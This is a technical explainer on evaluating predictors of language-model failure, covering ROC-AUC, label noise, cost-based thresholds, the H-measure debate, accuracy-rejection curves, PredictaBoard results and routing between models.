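Random grading errors lower ROC-AUC because they mix the two classes. If a grader randomly mislabels 10% of the inputs in a set with equal numbers of passes and failures, a true ROC-AUC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and a perfect predictor scores only 0.90.

The effect is larger when failures are rare. Suppose a model passes 950 inputs and fails 50, and a grader wrongly fails 50 of the correct answers, chosen at random. The grader has mislabeled only about 5% of the passes, but these make up half of the recorded failures. A true ROC-AUC of 0.80 then falls to 0.65. A few grading mistakes can therefore make a very accurate subject model seem hard to predict.

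Systematic labelling errors can raise or lower ROC-AUC and change which method looks best. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested methods that detect wrong answers after a model has written them. It used two sets of labels, one based on ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and one from a language model acting as judge. For a Llama model on three sets of questions, Eigenscore, which measures how much the model's internal states differ across several answers, averaged 0.763 with the ROUGE labels and 0.686 with the judge's. Another method, based on the model's uncertainty about each token, rose from 0.547 to 0.617. Semantic entropy hardly changed, from 0.751 to 0.760, so Eigenscore was slightly ahead of it with the ROUGE labels but clearly behind it with the judge's.

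Pre-generation predictors can have the same problem, and training can make it worse. If a grader tends to reject long but correct answers, a trained predictor may learn to predict failure on inputs that call for long answers. Testing with the same grader would then inflate the predictor's ROC-AUC. Grading a sample of the test answers by hand would reveal this pattern.

### What a fair comparison reports

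The safest comparison is to run both predictors on the same inputs for several subject models and give the results for each model separately. When this isn't possible, readers need enough detail to judge whether two published figures measure the same thing:

- **The labels.** A paper should name the grading rule, the number of runs per input and the decoding settings, and estimate how often the grader is wrong.
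- **The inputs.** Readers need the numbers of passes and failures for each model and dataset. Results for each dataset show whether a high overall figure only reflects differences between datasets.
- **The pairs.** The paper should say whether its ROC-AUC is pooled, per-model or question-wise, and how it averages the figures. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also recommend giving the share of pairs that come from the same model and task.
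- **The split.** This includes what the researchers held out, how they handled near-duplicates, and which data they used to choose between versions.
- **The information.** A predictor that reads only the text has a harder job than one with access to hidden states, a reference solution or the beginning of an answer.
- **The baselines.** Averages for each model, dataset and input show how much of the figure a predictor could get without ranking new inputs at all. Each baseline must face the same split as the predictor.
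- **The ceiling.** If the subject model samples its answers, repeated runs on some of the inputs show roughly how high the figure could go.

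## Using a predictor to reject, route or prioritise inputs

To act on a predictor's scores, an operator has to choose a threshold or decide how many inputs to check. ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how well the predictor works at the chosen one. It also leaves out how often the subject model fails and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### One threshold at different failure rates

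Suppose that at a certain threshold, a predictor flags half of the failures and 15% of the passes. If the scores in both classes followed bell curves of equal width, its ROC-AUC would be 0.77. The table shows the results of using this threshold on 1,000 inputs.

| Failure rate | Failures flagged | Passes flagged | Share of flags that are real failures | Failure rate among unflagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
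| 30% | 150 | 105 | 59% | 20% |
| 10% | 50 | 135 | 27% | 6% |
| 1% | 5 | about 149 | 3% | 0.6% |

The ROC curve is the same in all three rows. The share of flagged inputs that really fail drops because there are fewer failures to catch and more passes to flag by mistake. Even very accurate classifiers have this problem. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) gives the example of a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of its alarms are false.

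Flags can be useful even when few of the flagged inputs are real failures. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who checks only flagged inputs finds one failure in every 31 checks, compared with one in 100 when checking at random. Checking flagged inputs is worthwhile if catching a failure is worth more than the effort of 31 checks.

Benchmark designers often choose hard questions, so a model may fail a much smaller share of a company's real requests than of the benchmark's questions. If 59% of the predictor's flags were correct on the benchmark, the figure could be much lower on real requests. Grading the model's answers to a random sample of those requests gives a better estimate of its failure rate.

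### Setting the threshold from the costs

If the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, the costs determine the best threshold. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a human review costs *R* and an undetected failure costs *M*. Accepting an input with failure probability *p* then costs *p* × *M* on average, so a review is worthwhile when

*p* > *R* / *M*

If a review costs 1 and a failure costs 5, the operator should send an input to a person when its probability of failure is above 20%.

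In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) applied these costs to a classifier that sorted support tickets into eight categories. The classifier gave its confidence with its answer rather than before it, but the routing decision is the same. A logistic regression that sorted every ticket got 15.3% wrong, at an average cost of 0.763 per ticket. Gupta then chose a confidence threshold of 60% using a separate set of tickets, and sent every ticket below it to a person. This lowered the errors to 3.5% of all tickets and the average cost to 0.472. These figures imply that people handled about 30% of the tickets.

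The formula would have set the threshold at 80% confidence. On the tickets that Gupta used to choose the threshold, 80% cost 0.537 per ticket, compared with 0.461 for 60%. The classifier was therefore right on more than 80% of the tickets where its confidence was between 60% and 80%. It was underconfident, and trying several thresholds on graded tickets corrected for this.

Recalibration can't help if the scores don't rank some inputs above others. GPT-4o mini, prompted with a few examples, reported 100% confidence for every ticket but sorted only 46% correctly. Recalibration changed every score to 48%, close to its actual accuracy, but the ROC-AUC was still 0.5. At the 80% threshold, seven of the eight language model set-ups that Gupta tested would have sent every ticket to a person.

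The costs are hard to estimate. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied content moderation, where a model decides whether posts break the rules. They calculated the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and wage, and the cost of an undetected error from the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error, so it should pay off only when the failure probability is above 64%. However, their formula adds the cost of each error the system misses and also subtracts the same amount for each error it catches. This counts the benefit of catching an error twice and lowers the break-even point to 32%, so an operator who used the formula would pay for too many reviews.

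### When the lower ROC-AUC is the better choice

Two ROC curves cross if one predictor catches more failures at low false positive rates and the other catches more at high ones. Suppose predictor A flags 85% of failures and 30% of passes, while predictor B flags 50% of failures and 5% of passes. Both output only "flag" or "don't flag", so A's ROC-AUC is 0.775 and B's is 0.725.

Of 1,000 inputs, 100 are failures. A flags 355 inputs and misses 15 failures, while B flags 95 inputs and misses 50 failures. The table gives the total cost if each check costs $1.

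| Cost of a missed failure | No checks | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $500 | $430 | $345 |
| $20 | $2,000 | $655 | $1,095 |

Despite its lower ROC-AUC, B is cheaper as long as a missed failure costs less than about $7.40. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects ROC curves to cross often, because researchers usually compare classifiers of similar quality. Hand cites a comparison on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

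### Hand's objection to ROC-AUC

Hand also made a more fundamental objection, which applies even if the curves don't cross. Someone who doesn't yet know how serious each kind of error will be might want to average a predictor's losses over a range of possible severities. Hand showed that ROC-AUC can be read as such an average, but it weights the possible severities differently for each predictor.

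The argument starts from the fact that each ratio of costs has its own best threshold. With calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 50% is best if a false alarm and a missed failure are equally costly. A threshold of 5% is best if a missed failure costs 19 times as much. Suppose the operator always uses the best threshold, and the costs of the two errors add up to 1. If *F* is the failure rate, then

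average loss = 2 × *F* × (1 − *F*) × (1 − ROC-AUC)

This equation holds only if each threshold's weight is the share of the predictor's scores that lie near it. If most of those scores are close to 50%, ROC-AUC mainly reflects situations where the two errors are about equally bad, and if most are close to 5%, it mainly reflects situations where a missed failure is far worse. But how bad each error is depends on the application, not on the predictor. Hand likens comparing predictors by ROC-AUC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

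Hand proposed the *H measure*, which uses the same weights for every predictor. By default, it gives most weight to situations where the two kinds of error are about equally bad and little to those where one is far worse. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none, and unlike ROC-AUC it depends on the failure rate. Hand admits that the default weights are somewhat arbitrary and recommends that people who know more about how bad each error is choose their own weights.

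Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from assuming that operators always find the best threshold, which they consider too optimistic. They assumed instead that the operator uses the score of a randomly chosen input as the threshold, whatever the costs are. If all cost ratios are equally likely, on a scale that also adjusts for the sizes of the two classes, then

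expected loss = (1 − ROC-AUC) / 2 + 1/4

A perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25 and a random one 0.5. The weights on the costs are now the same for every predictor, so the objection no longer applies. The H measure is a variation on an older measure, the area under the cost curve.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, replied that this reading is consistent but rarely realistic, because setting the threshold at a random input's score assumes that the operator is as likely to flag nearly all inputs as hardly any. They accept that ROC-AUC is coherent for screening, where a budget fixes the share of inputs to check, but few people consider every possible budget equally likely.

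The right measure therefore depends on how the operator will set the threshold. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) shows this with two models trained on the same data. The naive Bayes model had a ROC-AUC of 0.791 and the decision tree 0.671. The table gives their expected losses when all *cost proportions* (the cost of one kind of error divided by the sum of the costs of both) are equally likely.

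| How the operator sets the threshold | Matching measure | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at a score of 0.5 | Accuracy | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At a score equal to the cost proportion | Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of inputs flagged equals the cost proportion | ROC-AUC | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks inputs better, but its scores are poor probability estimates, so it is the better choice only if the operator sets the threshold by rank.

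Both sides accept that ROC-AUC is the probability that a failure outranks a pass. They disagree about how to average over unknown costs. An operator who knows the costs or the budget can calculate the loss at the relevant threshold without settling the dispute.

### Accuracy after rejecting inputs

An *accuracy-rejection curve* is more useful than a ROC curve for operators who can't quantify the harm of an error but know how many errors they can tolerate. It shows the subject model's accuracy on the inputs that remain after the operator rejects a given share, starting with those the predictor rates most likely to fail. The curve begins at the model's accuracy on all inputs and, by convention, ends at 100% when the operator rejects everything.

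*Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2010) introduced these curves for medical classifiers and showed that the best classifier can change when classifiers are allowed to reject cases. In one simulation, a support vector machine was more accurate than a random forest when both classified every case (87% against 85%), but the random forest was more accurate when each could reject half the cases.

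The *predictably valid region* is the largest share of inputs that an operator can accept while keeping the error rate within a limit. Suppose two predictors rank the ten inputs used earlier to explain ROC-AUC from most to least risky. The first order is F, F, P, F, P, P, P, F, P, P, and the second is P, F, F, F, P, F, P, P, P, P. Both predictors have a ROC-AUC of 0.79. The table shows the subject model's accuracy when the operator accepts only the safest inputs.

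| Inputs accepted | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 83% | 83% |
| 7 | 71% | 71% |
| 8 | 75% | 63% |
| 9 | 67% | 56% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% |

If the operator tolerates 20% errors, the region is 60% for both predictors. With a limit of 10%, it is 20% for the first predictor and 40% for the second. With a limit of 25%, it is 80% for the first and 60% for the second.

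Researchers get a somewhat optimistic estimate of the region if they measure it on the same inputs they used to choose the threshold. In practice, an operator has to choose the threshold on earlier inputs, and the error rate on new ones may exceed the limit.

### Results from PredictaBoard

Pacchiardi and colleagues made the predictably valid region the main measure of PredictaBoard because a measure of the predictor alone can be high even when the model is useless. If a model fails every input, a predictor that always forecasts failure is never wrong and has a perfect Brier score. ROC-AUC can't be calculated, since there are no passes to compare with the failures. The predictably valid region, however, is zero because any input the operator accepts will fail.

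The region can also be large just because the model passes most inputs. If a model passes 95% of inputs, an operator who tolerates 10% errors can accept everything, even with a worthless predictor. The measure is therefore useful for choosing a model and predictor together, but not for judging how well the predictor works.

The benchmark covers 41 models, of which 38 are open models with up to 95 billion parameters and three are versions of GPT-4o. For each model, the researchers trained 12 predictors, making 492 model-predictor pairs. Each predictor combined one of four ways of turning text into numbers (OpenAI embeddings, two older kinds of word vectors, and counts of short word sequences) with one of three classifiers (XGBoost and two versions of logistic regression). The researchers trained all the predictors on one part of MMLU-Pro.

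On the test part of MMLU-Pro, most pairs had a ROC-AUC close to 0.5, and only a few came near 0.7. None of the four kinds of text features was consistently best. Only accurate models had high ROC-AUCs, although some accurate models had low ones.

With the best pairs, the operator could accept many inputs when the required accuracy was 80%. The share accepted fell sharply at 90% and was close to zero for every pair above 95%. The most accurate model passed 75% of the questions. For a model with that pass rate, a predictor with a ROC-AUC of 0.70 would let the operator accept 82% of the inputs at a required accuracy of 80%, 24% at 90%, and only 3% at 95%, assuming its scores for passes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. A predictor with a moderately good ROC-AUC can therefore be nearly useless when errors must be rare.

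The ranking of the pairs also changed with the required accuracy. In one comparison, one pair had the larger region at 80% accuracy and the other had the larger region at 90%. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the most accurate model, the accuracy-rejection curve varied substantially between predictors.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the mistakes of the best pair at 80%, this version of GPT-4o with a logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings. The failures the predictor had rated safest were short questions that looked easy. The passes it had rated riskiest were long questions, many about law or engineering. The researchers conclude that the predictor's estimates were reasonable and that the model was at fault. But the same pattern would appear if the predictor relied heavily on length and subject, which are weak evidence of whether a short question contains a trap.

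Results were weaker on BIG-Bench Hard. Calibration worsened most, and the regions were smaller. The best pairs also changed, and the researchers suggest that the best pairs on familiar questions may not generalise best. But part of the change occurred because they had no BIG-Bench Hard results for the GPT-4o models, so the best pair at 80% on MMLU-Pro could not appear in the new ranking.

These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier and predictors that read only the text. A more accurate model would have a larger region even if its predictor had the same ROC-AUC.

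### Which measure fits which use

| Use | Measure that fits | What the operator needs to know besides ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an input or passing it to a person | Predictably valid region for a fixed error limit, or average cost if the costs are known | Failure rate, costs or error limit, and calibration if the threshold comes from a formula |
| Routing between models | Accuracy of the whole system at each level of spending | Price and pass rate of each model, and calibration across models |
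| Choosing which tests to label | Failures found within the labelling budget | Size of the budget and failure rate |

When a predictor is used to refuse inputs, poor calibration matters less if the operator has enough graded inputs to choose the threshold by trial, as Gupta did. The graded inputs should resemble the ones the system will receive, because a threshold that meets the error limit on one dataset may not meet it on another.

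### Routing

A router compares scores for different models on the same input, so ranking the inputs well for each model is not enough. Suppose one predictor gives model A a success probability of 0.9 on every input A passes and 0.8 on every input A fails, while another gives model B 0.7 on passes and 0.6 on fails. Both predictors have a ROC-AUC of 1, but a router that picks the higher score would always choose A, even for inputs that only B can pass. Calibrating both predictors would fix this.

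A router also has to predict whether switching models will help, not just whether the first model will fail. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, explain the difference with a small and a large model. Both pass the easy inputs and fail the hardest ones, so paying for the large model helps only on inputs of medium difficulty. Ranking inputs by difficulty puts the hardest ones first, where the large model doesn't help. On GSM8K, the number of steps in a problem's reference solution had a ROC-AUC of only 0.522 for predicting whether the large model would help.

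Their own router ranked problems by how much ten answers from the small model differed in meaning. This ranking identified the small model's mistakes with a ROC-AUC of 0.871, and made the system up to nine percentage points more accurate than sending the same number of random problems to the large model. But if a router generates *k* small-model answers per input and sends a share *r* of inputs on to the large model, it uses less compute than always using the large model only if one large-model answer takes more compute than *k*/(1 − *r*) small-model answers. With ten answers and 30% of inputs sent on, a large-model answer must take more than 14.3 times the compute of a small-model answer. The large model in one of their pairs was only about 12 times the size of the small one, so routing would probably have taken more compute than using the large model for everything.

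Predicting before generation avoids most of this expense because each input goes to only one model. The operator saves money on every input the cheaper model handles, minus the cost of the predictor.

Even a perfect router may still raise accuracy only slightly, because it can beat the large model only on inputs that the small model passes and the large one fails. If these make up 3% of the inputs, routing can raise accuracy by at most three percentage points over always using the large model. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend checking this limit before testing any router on a benchmark.

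A high ROC-AUC can't replace a test of the whole system. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.922 for detecting wrong answers by comparing them with retrieved documents. But 73% of the answers were wrong, and the experiment did not measure how many of those wrong answers a stronger model would have corrected. The paper warns that the figure is not evidence that routing would improve accuracy.

*LLM Router* (2026), which predicts from activations on the prompt, reports ROC-AUC and the Brier score for each model but judges the router by its accuracy at different costs. These results need a comparison with simple alternatives, such as always using one model or choosing at random. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiment on MATH, one fixed reasoning level saved about as much as routing. An operator can also use a single threshold to decide when to escalate to a larger model. *UCCI* (2026) proves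 that, under certain conditions, a threshold on a calibrated error probability gives the lowest cost.

### Choosing which tests to label

A tester with a fixed labelling budget needs only the order of the scores, so calibration doesn't matter. This is the screening case in which Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that ROC-AUC is coherent. If every budget from 0% to 100% of the inputs is equally likely, the average share of failures that the tester finds is

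*F*/2 + (1 − *F*) × ROC-AUC

where *F* is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 20% and a ROC-AUC of 0.75, this average is 70%, compared with 50% for random selection and 90% for a perfect ranking.

A tester who can label only 2% of the inputs gains nothing from a good ranking of the other 98%. Failure@*N*, with *N* set to the number of inputs the tester can label, measures how well a predictor finds failures within that budget. In the Clotho experiments, Failure@*N* and ROC-AUC sometimes favoured different predictors.

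To compare failure@*N* with random selection, the tester also needs the failure rate across all inputs. The tester can't estimate this from the top-ranked inputs, because the predictor picked them as likely to fail, so part of the testing budget should go to a random sample.
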